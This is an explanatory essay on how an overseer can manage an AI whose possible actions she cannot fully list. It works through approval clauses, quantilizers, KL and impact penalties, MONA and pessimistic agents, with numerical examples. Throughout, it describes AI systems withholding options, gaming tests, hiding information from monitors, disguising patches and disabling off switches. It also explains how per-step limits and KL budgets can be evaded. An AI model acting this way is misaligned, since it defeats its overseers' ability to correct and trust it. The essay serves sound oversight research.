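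She infers that the AI prefers 0.55 to both 0.5 and 1, which would be true for any damage between 0.525 and 0.775. Her ideal method averages 0.55 over that range, so the proposal looks excellent and she accepts it. But the damage is actually 0.55 and her ideal is 0.45, so she would have done better to refuse and let the AI use 0.5.

If the overseer had known about every method, she would have noticed that the AI didn't propose 0.54 or 0.56, and worked out the damage exactly. But she can't infer anything from the absence of proposals she has never thought of. Auster and Pavoni call this a coarse inference. She therefore accepts any new method below 1, so the AI uses its own ideal method every time and the cap no longer has any effect.

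Auster and Pavoni show that the overseer approves a new action only if she would have been willing to add it to the original list. So the AI gains nothing by proposing an action that she already knew about and left out, and it can't get approval for an action that looks bad to her given the range of circumstances she infers. Her mistakes come from inferring that range incorrectly.

If the AI's early disclosures stayed the same, she would gain from the clause on average. In this example, she would do better to refuse half of the proposals that fill the gap in her list, because the AI would then use the lighter method at 0.717. But she loses less by accepting those than she gains by accepting the other half, where the AI would otherwise use the method at 0.883, which is much too heavy. More generally, she gains on average if she would rather permit a continuous range than one with gaps, as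 she would here, and if the two sides settle on the equilibrium in which she accepts the most proposals. However, the clause changes what the AI discloses early on. A person can't become unaware of an action again, so an AI that can reveal methods later has a reason to hold them back until it knows which one it wants.

She gains overall if she already knows a method close enough to the right cap. In this example, that means within about 0.121 (1.21 times the bias) of 0.8.

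| Methods the overseer knows at the start | Her expected loss, fixed list | Her expected loss, approval clause | What the AI can use with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.0095 | 0.0100 | Everything |
| 0 to 0.7 | 0.0095 | 0.0093 | 0 to 0.9 |
| 0 to 0.75 | 0.0090 | 0.0089 | 0 to 0.85 |

The overseer's knowledge of the methods up to 0.7 didn't help her under a fixed list, but it limits how much the AI can hold back once the rule has an approval clause. An overseer who knows very little about the available methods does worse with the clause than without it.

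Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an overseer might learn something from how willing an AI is to ask for approval. A badly aligned AI loses more by being overruled than a well aligned one does, so readiness to ask could be a sign of good alignment. They warn that counting requests wouldn't be enough, because an AI could ask about matters on which it already agrees with the overseer and act alone on the rest. The overseer would have to look at what the AI asks about.

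### Ten rounds of the repair example

The overseer can also wait for a surprise and then change the reward. Suppose the repair job comes up ten times, the AI treats each round separately, and she recognizes the free patch as soon as the AI has used it. She could start with a quarter share and switch to a half share after the first surprise.

| Rule | Overseer's total if her list is complete | Her total if the AI also has the free patch |
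|---|---|---|
| Quarter share throughout | 600 | 75 |
| Half share throughout | 400 | 400 |
| Quarter share, raised to a half after the first surprise | 600 | 367.5 |

When the patch exists, the amendable rule does nearly as well as the half share because she has only one bad round. It is better on average than a fixed half share if the probability that the AI has the patch is below 86%, compared with 38% for a single round. More rounds strengthen the case for starting with the amendable rule, because she loses 32.5 once if the patch exists but saves 20 in every round if it doesn't.

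She can do better against the patch itself than with a half share. If she can block the patch and keep the quarter share, her total is 547.5. If she can't block it, raising the share to just above 2/7 gives a total of about 522. Both responses protect her only against the action she has seen, whereas the half share gives her a lower total but also guards against actions she still hasn't thought of.

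She may have trouble recognizing the patch, because in this example she sees only whether the machine works. An honest repair fails one time in five, and a patch fails nine times in ten. If she raises the share after the first failure, she will often do so needlessly, and her expected total with a complete list drops from 600 to about 489. With the patch, it is about 364. If she waits for two failures in a row, she has fewer false alarms but reacts more slowly to a real problem, and the totals are about 576 with a complete list and 324 with the patch.

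### An AI that looks ahead

These totals change if the AI cares about later rounds. An honest repair earns it nothing at a quarter share but 20 at a half share, so it has an incentive to surprise the overseer. Using the patch once earns it 2.5 immediately and 180 over the next nine rounds. It would use the patch even if the only benefit were changing the rule.

An AI with no unlisted action can use the same approach if failures trigger the change. It does nothing in the first round, so the machine stays broken and the overseer raises the share. She gets 0 in that round and 40 in each of the other nine, for a total of 360. With a far-sighted AI, the amendable rule can therefore give her 360 when her list is complete and 367.5 when the AI shows her the patch. Both are less than the 400 she would get from a fixed half share.

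She can remove this incentive by responding in a way that doesn't benefit the AI, such as blocking the patch and keeping the quarter share. But the AI then has an incentive to avoid discovery, because it earns 25 from ten unnoticed patches and only 2.5 if she catches the first one. If it can affect what she sees, it has a reason to make a patch look like an honest repair that failed.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss compensating the agent for accepting a change, as parties to an ordinary contract often do when they renegotiate. Here the overseer could offer slightly more than 25 for a full description of the patch, then block it. She would end up with about 575 instead of 75. The amount she must offer depends on the original rule. Under a half share, the AI already prefers the honest repair to the patch, so she would not need to offer anything. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield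 recommend designing the first reward with later changes in mind. A standing offer would also reward the AI for looking for harmful actions that it could disclose to her in exchange for compensation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield report that earlier researchers were not optimistic about building a powerful AI that neither resists nor manipulates changes to its reward.

### What the overseer can learn from a surprise

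Schipper models repeated surprises as a discovery process. The players start in a game that some of them see incompletely. After playing it, they move to a "discovered version" with the same moves and payoffs, in which each player is also aware of whatever came up during play. They then play that version, and the process repeats. Because players never lose awareness and a finite game has a limited number of actions to discover, the process must stop at a game in which nobody learns of anything new.

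As in deploy-or-hold, the overseer's list may still be incomplete by then. After she moves to a half share, the AI has no reason to use a free action that works with probability 0.15, so she never sees it. The action does no harm as long as the share stays at a half. If she later decides the share is too generous and cuts it to just above 2/7, the AI earns 4.3 from this action but only 2.9 from an honest repair.

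In another of Schipper's examples, a principal and her agent would both do best if he did his ordinary work and she followed it with a helpful step that only she knows about. Because he is unaware of that step, he instead chooses an action she had never thought of. She discovers his action, but he never does the ordinary work that would have revealed hers, and they stay with a worse result. Schipper notes that she would like to tell him, but she can't communicate with him in the game. An approval clause could help in cases like this, since the overseer can reply to a request with an alternative.

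Schipper assumes that the players are impatient and consider only the current game, partly to rule out one player deliberately teaching another. The far-sighted AI in the repair example does this. Schipper shows what can happen without this restriction by treating two rounds as one longer game. In the first round, one player takes an outside option only to make the other aware that it exists. When she turns it down in the second round, the other player infers that she must expect something better and coordinates on the result she prefers.

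Liu (2022), in *Robust Contracts with Exploration*, combines learning with Carroll's worst-case approach. A principal hires a series of agents, one per period, and knows only some of their actions. After each period she observes the action that the agent chose, including its cost and the probability of each result, and then sets the next contract to maximize her guarantee. What she can learn depends on how the agents' actions are related:

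| Assumption about later agents | What the principal learns from an observed action |
|---|---|
| Their unlisted actions are unrelated to earlier ones | Nothing about later periods |
| They have all the earlier actions and possibly more | That the action is available from now on |
| They have exactly the same actions | That the action is available, and that nothing else paid the earlier agent more |

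In the repair example, a half share guarantees the overseer 20 in any one round. If the actions available in different rounds are unrelated, she can do no better than offer the same share each time. If the AI may gain actions but never loses any, a good surprise helps her. For example, if the AI uses the better repair in the first round, she learns of an action that produces 90 on average at a cost of 10, so she can cut the share to one third and raise her guarantee to 40. Seeing the free patch doesn't raise her guarantee under this assumption, because the patch is worse than the honest repair and the next surprise could be anything.

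If the set of actions is fixed, the overseer learns something even from a bad surprise. An AI that chose the patch at a quarter share earned 2.5, so none of its actions would have earned it more at that share. This rules out many of the actions that made a low share dangerous. With a share of about 0.4, she is now guaranteed 38 a round, and she gets about 48 if the AI makes the honest repair. Liu's general rule is to take a previous contract and add enough of the remaining output to persuade the agent to switch to the better action.

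She also learns something when no surprise occurs. If the AI makes the honest repair at a quarter share, which earns it nothing, then none of its available actions would have earned it anything. Repeating the quarter share therefore guarantees her 60, although the same share guaranteed her nothing in the first round.

Liu finds that a fixed share of output is still the best kind of reward in the first period under all three assumptions, and in later periods if the principal has used only fixed shares until then. The best size of the first share depends on the assumption. With two periods and one known action, the principal should pay more than in a single-period problem if the agents may gain actions, because a higher share makes it harder for valuable actions to stay hidden. If the set of actions is fixed, she should pay less, because reusing the first contract is then worth more to her.

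An overseer of AI should be slow to assume that the set of possible actions is fixed. It grows whenever the AI gets a new tool, and replacing one model with another may both add and remove actions. Liu's agents also care only about their own period, whereas a single AI that works in every period might choose the patch at first to hide something it values more, or to get a higher share. The overseer would then learn little from its choice about what else it can do. Liu acknowledges that observing the chosen action is a strong assumption too, and suggests treating each period as a long stretch of work during which the principal can figure out what the agent is doing.

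### Surprises that go unnoticed or do too much damage

A rule that the overseer can amend protects her only after she notices the problem. Each round in which she doesn't notice the patch leaves her with 32.5 less than a fixed half share would. If she notices after five rounds, her total is 237.5. If she never notices, it is 75, the same as if she had no right to change the rule. OpenAI took months to find some of its incidents from June 2026, and an AI that runs thousands of tasks a day could complete far more than ten rounds in that time.

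The overseer must also be able to absorb the first loss. The unlisted method from earlier repairs the machine with probability 0.9 but destroys customer records, and under a quarter share the AI prefers it to an honest repair. If the records are worth 500, the overseer loses 432.5 in the first round. If she then blocks the method and gets 60 in each of the remaining rounds, she finishes with 107.5. If the records are worth more than 607.5, she can't make up the loss in ten rounds and would have done better never to use the AI. Raising the share to a half after the surprise wouldn't help, because the AI would still earn more from the destructive method.

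More rounds would let the overseer recover from a larger loss, but only if those rounds take place. A company that has lost its customers' records may have no more machines to repair. If the first surprise is that the AI has found a way to disable the off switch or write its own permissions, the overseer still has the formal right to change the rule but may no longer be able to enforce the change.

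## Keeping the AI close to trusted behaviour

If an overseer changes her rule only after the AI surprises her, the first loss has already happened. She can make that loss less likely by starting from a base policy she trusts, such as the way human technicians work, and limiting how far the AI may depart from it. She doesn't have to name any harmful action, but she does have to know that the base policy rarely does serious harm and that her limit measures the kind of departure that matters.

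### Choosing at random among the better actions

*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces Jessica Taylor's design for an AI called a quantilizer. Taylor was concerned about AIs that maximize a score that leaves out something their operators care about. For example, an AI that maximizes its stock market winnings does not take into account whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by score, keeps the best-scoring fraction *q*, and picks one at random, with the same relative probabilities as under the base policy.

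Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that the base policy takes action *a*, and *H*(*a*) the harm it does, which is never negative. The quantilizer discards some actions and scales up the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely, so the quantilizer's probability *Q*(*a*) is at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. Multiplying by the harm and adding up over all actions gives

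Σ *Q*(*a*)*H*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*)*H*(*a*).

If the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster and *q* is 0.01, the quantilizer has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action scores in the top 1%, but the overseer doesn't need to know whether that is true. No rule that makes some action more than 100 times as likely can offer the same guarantee, because all the harm might come from that action.

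In the repair example, suppose the score is the chance that the machine works, and the overseer has never thought of the method that destroys customer records worth 500.

| Method | Chance of working | How often technicians use it | How often a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick clean | 0.5 | 38.999% | 0 |
| Honest repair | 0.8 | 60% | 89.99% |
| Better repair | 0.9 | 1% | 10% |
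| Method that destroys records | 0.9 | 0.001% | 0.01% |

The average output rises from about 68 to 81, and the expected loss of records rises from 0.005 to 0.05. An AI that maximized the score would have no reason to prefer the better repair to the destructive method, and could lose the overseer 500 on every job. But the quantilizer rarely uses the better repair, because technicians rarely use it, and it would never use the repair if they never did.

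The overseer needs good evidence that the base policy is safe. If she has records of 10,000 jobs without a disaster, she can be 95% confident only that its disaster rate is below about 3 in 10,000. With *q* at 0.01, the bound on the AI's disaster rate is then about 3%. To be equally confident that the base policy's rate is below one in a million, she would need about three million jobs without a disaster. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the base policy to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where a random pick is very likely safe, and raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from.

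Researchers also disagree about whether the added safety justifies the lower performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says limits of this kind are unlikely to be worth the lost performance, because they restrict all of an AI's planning, not only the dangerous parts. The forum post *When to use quantilization* argues that quantilizing beats plain imitation when some fairly common actions do much better than the average action, as the honest repair did in the table.

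Developers of language models already use something similar. In best-of-*N* sampling, the model writes *N* answers and a scoring program picks the one it scores highest. This makes no answer more than *N* times as likely as it would be in a single sample, so the bound on harm is the same as for a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*N*. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments with a small model in which the quality of the chosen answers, as measured by a more trusted scorer, eventually fell as *N* increased.

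*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) adds a safety filter that answers must pass to win. On prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, a larger *N* raised the winner's score but also made it more likely that the winner was an unsafe answer the filter had missed. With a different scoring program, this trend reversed. These results are consistent with the bound, which gives little protection when the base policy often does harm. If 1% of a model's answers to such prompts are unsafe, a batch of 100 has about a 63% chance of containing at least one unsafe answer, and best-of-100 could pick an unsafe answer from every batch that contains one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) therefore keeps the same sampling but lowers the scores of answers about which the scorer is uncertain.

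### When the limit applies to each step separately

The bound of 1/*q* holds for a single choice. Suppose the AI must take three unusual steps in a row to destroy the records: read an administrator password, turn off the backups and reformat a disk. Technicians take each step about one time in a hundred, even after taking the ones before it, so they complete the sequence about one time in a million.

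If the AI quantilizes over complete plans with *q* at 0.01, it carries out this plan at most one time in ten thousand. If it quantilizes at each step instead, and each of the three steps scores highest when its turn comes, it takes all three with certainty. This makes each step 100 times as likely and the whole sequence a million times as likely. A reviewer who looked at one step at a time would see only actions that technicians take every week or so.

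Over *T* steps, the bound weakens to (1/*q*)^*T*. To limit the whole sequence to a factor of 100, the overseer would have to set *q* to about 0.63 for ten steps and 0.995 for a thousand. At 0.995, the AI does little more than imitate the base policy. The AI can avoid this weakening by choosing among complete plans, but it then has to draw whole plans from the base policy, including how it would respond to everything it might find along the way.

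The damage is smaller when the harms at different steps are unrelated. If the AI does a thousand separate jobs, each with a disaster probability of at most one in ten thousand, the chance of at least one disaster is at most just under 10%. For technicians it would be about 0.1%, so the AI's risk could still be roughly 100 times theirs.

### Penalties on statistical distance

Developers usually keep language models close to a base policy with a penalty during training, instead of a quantilizer. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which compares the new policy π with the base policy β:

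KL(π‖β) = Σ π(*a*) ln(π(*a*)/β(*a*)).

The KL divergence of a policy from the base policy is measured in nats and is zero when the two are identical. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 makes each action it keeps 100 times as likely, so its divergence from the base policy is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

A limit on KL divergence doesn't guarantee the quantilizer's limit on each action. KL is an average over actions, so an AI can make one action far more likely and stay within the limit by behaving normally otherwise. With a limit of 4.6 nats, it could raise the probability of a disaster from one in a million to about 38%, compared with one in ten thousand for the quantilizer. Capping the score helps, because if scores run from 0 to *M* and the KL penalty has weight λ, an AI that maximizes the score minus the penalty makes no action more than *e*^(*M*/λ) times as likely as under the trusted behaviour.

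One advantage of KL over other measures is that the distance becomes infinite if the AI gives any positive probability to an action that has zero probability under the base policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, lacks this property. A limit of 0.05 would let the AI take a disastrous action 5% of the time even if the base policy never did.

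Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object in *MONA* that an AI's distance from its base policy has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. An AI that starts answering in French has moved far from an English-speaking base policy without doing any harm, but a single wrong command can be only a short distance from that policy.

### When the base policy is a learned imitation

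The base policy for a language model is a model trained to predict the trusted humans, rather than the humans themselves. Cohen and colleagues argue that this undermines the penalty. Suppose the trusted humans are technicians who never send customer data to outsiders. Data from a limited number of technicians can't establish this with certainty, so the trained model might give such an action a probability of one in a thousand. An AI that copied the model exactly would have a KL of zero from its base policy but an infinite KL from the technicians.

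Their main theorem concerns situations that have never occurred before. It assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the humans' behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The argument has four steps:

1. For any explanation of how the humans behave, there is another that agrees with it until some unprecedented event and afterwards predicts actions that pursue the AI's reward.
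2. The program for the second explanation is only slightly longer, because describing the event, the reward and a search for high-reward actions takes little code.
3. All the evidence so far fits both explanations equally well, so the imitator has to keep giving the second one some weight.
4. The AI can wait for the event and then follow the second explanation, at a cost in KL that depends only on the extra length of the program.

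If the extra length is 100 bits, for example, the AI incurs a one-time penalty of about 69 nats and can then pursue its reward for as long as it runs. More training data hardly helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that it makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but extraordinarily slowly. They compare this to the trouble that developers of self-driving cars have with road conditions missing from their enormous datasets.

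One experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation and received a reward for each student reply, based on how positive the reply sounded. Over the whole conversation, it could depart from the base model by 10 or 20 nats. With the 20-nat limit, it learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which each received a neutral score of 0.5, and the agent could fit many of them into the conversation. The first few silences used up most of the 20 nats, because after those the base model also assigned a high probability to further silence.

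A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the base policy shows about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations features a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. Lengthening the conversation under the same 20-nat budget increased the proportion of silences, even though the average distance per word fell. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should limit the total distance over a task rather than the distance per word.

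The experiment shows an AI using a small budget to switch to behaviour that the trusted humans probably never show, which is the step an overseer should worry about. It does not confirm the theorem, because nobody can build the ideal imitator and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether high-reward behaviour is generally simple. They propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible explanation and asks for help with the remaining probability. They don't yet know how to build a practical version.

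### Comparing the states the AI reaches

Small changes in behaviour can add up to a very different result. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a program that controls insulin for simulated diabetes patients. Its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so it learns to give slightly less each time than the base policy does, and the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

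Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often the two policies reach each state of the world and take each action there. They measure the difference by the chi-squared divergence (χ²), the average ratio of new to old probability under the new policy, minus 1. The proxy reward, which the AI is trained on, must have a correlation *r* with the true reward across the situations that the base policy visits. They prove that

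gain in true reward ≥ (1/*r*) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)),

with both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy. For a one-step task, χ² is 1/*q* − 1 for a quantilizer. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and proxy rewards follow a bell curve. Choosing from the best half raises the proxy by 0.8 standard deviations and guarantees a true gain of about 0.25. Choosing from the best 1% raises the proxy by 2.7, but the theorem then allows the true reward to fall by as much as 4.1.

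They compared penalties on actions with penalties on states and actions in four simulated environments. These are the true rewards, where higher is better:

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | χ² penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
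| Insulin control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

Each figure uses the penalty strength that worked best for the true reward. An overseer doesn't have the true reward, so she can't choose the strength this way. The penalty on states and actions also worked well over a wider range of strengths, which is more useful to her. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that use tools or work over many turns.

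Comparing states helps with unlisted actions. If technicians never leave a machine with its records gone, that state is far from the base policy however the AI reaches it. But the description of the state has to include the records. If it covers only whether the machine works, the destructive method and an honest repair lead to the same state. In practice, the penalty also relies on a neural network trained to tell the two policies' situations apart, and the network may misclassify a new situation.

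### Penalties on what the AI changes

An impact penalty doesn't need a model of trusted people. It compares each action with doing nothing. In attainable utility preservation (AUP), the overseer writes down several auxiliary goals, which don't have to be things she wants. For each goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most the AI could achieve if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the adjusted reward as

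*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing).

The division makes the penalty independent of the units in which she measures the goals. Suppose the auxiliary goals for a repair job are to send every customer a letter and to have spare parts in the store, and the AI could achieve 10 on each if it did nothing. An honest repair uses a part and lowers the second figure to 9, so its penalty is 1/20 of λ. The destructive method lowers the first figure to 0, so its penalty is half of λ. If the reward is the expected output, the honest repair earns 80 − 0.05λ and the destructive method 90 − 0.5λ. The AI prefers the honest repair when λ is between about 22 and 1,600, and prefers doing nothing when λ is higher.

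The overseer never thought of the destructive method or listed the records as something to protect. The penalty works because one of her goals happens to depend on the records. If she had chosen only the goal about spare parts, the destructive method would have had no penalty. *Low impact agency* (2023) explains the hope behind AUP, which is that actions with a large impact make many goals easier or harder to achieve, so a varied set of goals will usually include some that are affected. The penalty also applies when an action makes a goal easier to achieve, which discourages the AI from gaining power.

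*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) tested this last feature in a small simulated world with an off switch. The AI disabled the switch when the penalty counted only decreases, but left it alone when the penalty counted changes in both directions.

The penalty also depends on what counts as "doing nothing". *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) describes three baselines. The first is the starting state, but using it penalizes the AI for changes it had no part in. The second is the state that would exist if the AI had never acted. With this baseline, an AI rewarded for saving a vase from breaking might save it, collect the reward and then break it, because the vase would have broken without the AI. The paper recommends the third, "stepwise inaction", which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. In the 2018 tests,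 AUP with this baseline was among the designs that did best across all the environments.

However, stepwise inaction can fail to penalise a harmful sequence of actions. Suppose the AI starts a script that will delete the records tomorrow. The penalty today is close to zero because the AI could still cancel the script and send every customer a letter. Tomorrow, the AI lets the script delete the records by doing nothing, which by definition has no penalty.

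### An impact penalty for language-model agents

AUP is hard to apply to language models because nobody can calculate the *Q* values. Overman and Bayati replace them with scores from a group of weaker AI reviewers. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a safe baseline action. They also adjust the penalty's weight, λ, automatically, raising it after a harmful result and lowering it after a safe one, so that the long-run rate of harm stays near a target.

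The researchers tested this on 300 real software issues. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal patch, a medium one and a thorough one. Half the time, they instructed it to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten reviewers, running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each saw the patch and four random files. The minimal patch was the baseline. The last column of the table, a comparison the paper doesn't make, gives the share of issues solved by ignoring the reviewers and picking at random between the minimal and thorough patches, in the proportion that gives the same rate of flaws.

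| Rule | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved | Issues solved by picking at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Penalty, target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Penalty, target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets closely, but it solved only a few more issues than picking at random would have. The reviewers' scores therefore seem to have been little help in telling flawed patches from sound ones, and most of the safety came from using the thorough patch less often. A second test, on a text-based adventure game, was more encouraging. With a target of 15%, the rate of ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the AI earned about as much reward as before.

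The automatic adjustment depends on the overseer learning, after each task, whether the chosen action did harm. Overman and Bayati's guarantee still holds with some noise and delay in that information, but the adjustment can't respond to a kind of flaw the overseer never discovers. The guarantee also requires every action other than the baseline to have some penalty. If all the reviewers give an unlisted harmful action the same score as the baseline, no value of λ will discourage it. Because the method controls a long-run rate, Overman and Bayati consider it a poor fit for very rare catastrophes.

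### Rewarding approval instead of outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), changes the reward an AI is trained on. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the AI learns to choose the action with the highest total of present and later rewards. If a strange first step leads to a high reward ten steps later, training reinforces that step, even if nobody understands why it worked. Under MONA, the AI learns only from the reward for the current step plus the overseer's approval, which is her estimate of how useful the step will be later. She must give this approval without seeing what the step led to.

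They compared the two kinds of training in three settings, giving both the same rewards at each step:

- **Writing tests.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A grader checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it got a lower measured reward but did better on hidden, high-quality tests.
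- **Judging loans.** The same kind of model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, which a monitor failed to notice. With MONA, changing the nationality had no effect on its decisions.
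- **Pushing boxes.** In a simple grid world, a program earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole, after which a camera was supposed to end the game. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both. With MONA, it pushed in one box.

In the first setting, the overseer never had to recognize that trivial tests were a problem, because the reward for passing them came a step too late to affect how the model learned to write tests. Likewise, training doesn't reinforce an unlisted sequence of actions unless the overseer approves of each step for its own sake. But she also loses good sequences that she can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

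The protection disappears if approval depends on outcomes. In one version of the loan experiment, a summary's approval depended on how well a fixed copy of the model made the decision using it. The model soon learned to hide the nationality in its summaries again. An overseer who judges a step by its results, even simulated ones, may therefore reward a trick she hasn't noticed.

MONA also doesn't prevent a bad action that fits into a single step. In the first setting, the model could have written code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer, as some agents did in *ImpossibleBench*. The overseer therefore has to make the steps small enough to judge. But smaller steps mean more approvals, and the AI still has a reason to make each step look better to her than it is. MONA removes the reward for setting up a later trick, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that it doesn't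 guarantee the AI will never carry one out. A model might do so by accident or because of aims it acquired elsewhere.

The MONA paper recommends better monitoring for the systems of early 2025 and reserves MONA for AI whose failures people can no longer detect. It also describes an attempt to test MONA on two agents bidding against each other in a series of auctions, where ordinary training was expected to teach them to collude. The agents tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented collusion.

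## Planning for the worst case and deferring to a mentor

An overseer can also try to build an AI that is cautious about actions with uncertain results. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes such an AI mathematically. It plans for the worst case among the explanations of the world it finds plausible, and it sometimes hands a decision to a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. The overseer doesn't have to describe the harm she wants to avoid, but she must trust the mentor not to cause it.

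The agent starts with a collection of world-models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from the next action and everything that has happened so far. It gives every model a prior probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Before each action, it ranks the models by probability and adds them to a set, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds a number β between 0 and 1. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that any model in the set predicts, and it follows the policy whose lowest value is highest. Value is an average of future rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, with later rewards counting for less. The agent leaves out the least probable models because the worst case would be uninformative if it allowed for anything conceivable.

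Suppose the agent has three models and a choice between a familiar action and a novel one:

| World-model | Probability | Value of familiar action | Value of novel action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If β is 0.85, the first two models are enough, because their probabilities add up to 0.9. The novel action is worth 0.9 in both, so the agent takes it. If β is 0.95, the agent has to include the third model. The novel action is then worth only 0.1 in the worst case, so the agent takes the familiar one. An AI that maximized expected value would take the novel action, which is worth 0.82 on average.

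### When the agent asks

A cautious agent working alone would never find out whether the third model is right, because it would never try the novel action. The mentor can try it instead. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy from its current beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do if both were true. The agent lets the mentor choose the action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

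In the example with β at 0.95, the agent's own worst-case value is 0.7. Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would take the novel action, and the random margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Nine times in ten, the agent draws a model in which the novel action is worth 0.9. It then defers if the margin is below 0.2, which happens 10% of the time, so it defers at about 9% of steps overall. If the result of the mentor's action rules out the third model, the agent starts using the novel action itself. If the agent were sure that the mentor would take the familiar action, it would never defer.

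Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually nearly matches or exceeds the value of the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. Both results describe the long run, and neither limits how long the agent may take to perform well. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 1/2. The agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time, however high β is.

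### Why it avoids events that have never happened

The main safety result applies to unlisted actions. Suppose the AI could use the method from the earlier repairs that destroys customer records, and nobody has destroyed any records before. The proof has four steps:

1. Take the true world-model and make a copy that is identical until somebody destroys the records, after which the copy predicts a reward of zero forever.
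2. Until that happens, both models make the same predictions. No evidence can favour one over the other, so their probabilities stay in the same ratio.
3. If β is high enough, the copy probably always stays in the agent's set. The worst-case value of destroying the records is then zero.
4. The agent therefore takes some other action, or asks the mentor if every action has a worst-case value of zero.

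The proof applies beyond customer records because the agent's collection contains a similar copy for every event that a program can recognize from the history and the proposed action, within limits on computing time and memory. It therefore covers harms that the designers can't specify. For any one such event, the probability that the agent causes it before the mentor does is at most (1 − β)/*w*, where *w* is the prior probability of the copy. If *w* is one in a million and the overseer wants 99% confidence, she needs a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that she can improve these figures by letting the mentor act alone at first, since the true model and its copies gain probability as other models fail.

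The bound covers one event at a time, and no setting of β can make the agent avoid everything new, because every moment is new in some respect, such as the time on the clock. The overseer gets useful protection only from events whose copies have a prior probability well above 1 − β. If the agent gives higher priors to shorter programs, these are the events that a short program can identify. "The records are gone" is a simple idea to a person, but a program that recognizes it from commands and screen output may be long.

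The same proof removes a reason to cause such events as a step towards something else. If nobody has ever disabled the off switch, doing so is probably worth nothing in the agent's worst case, so it can't be a useful part of a plan. Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism discourages tampering with rewards. An agent might be unsure whether its reward depends on the number an operator types or on how satisfied the operator is. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by taking over the keyboard to find out, but a pessimistic agent would assume that the reward depends on satisfaction, in which case the takeover presumably earns little. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as motivation, not as a settled result.

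### What the guarantee assumes

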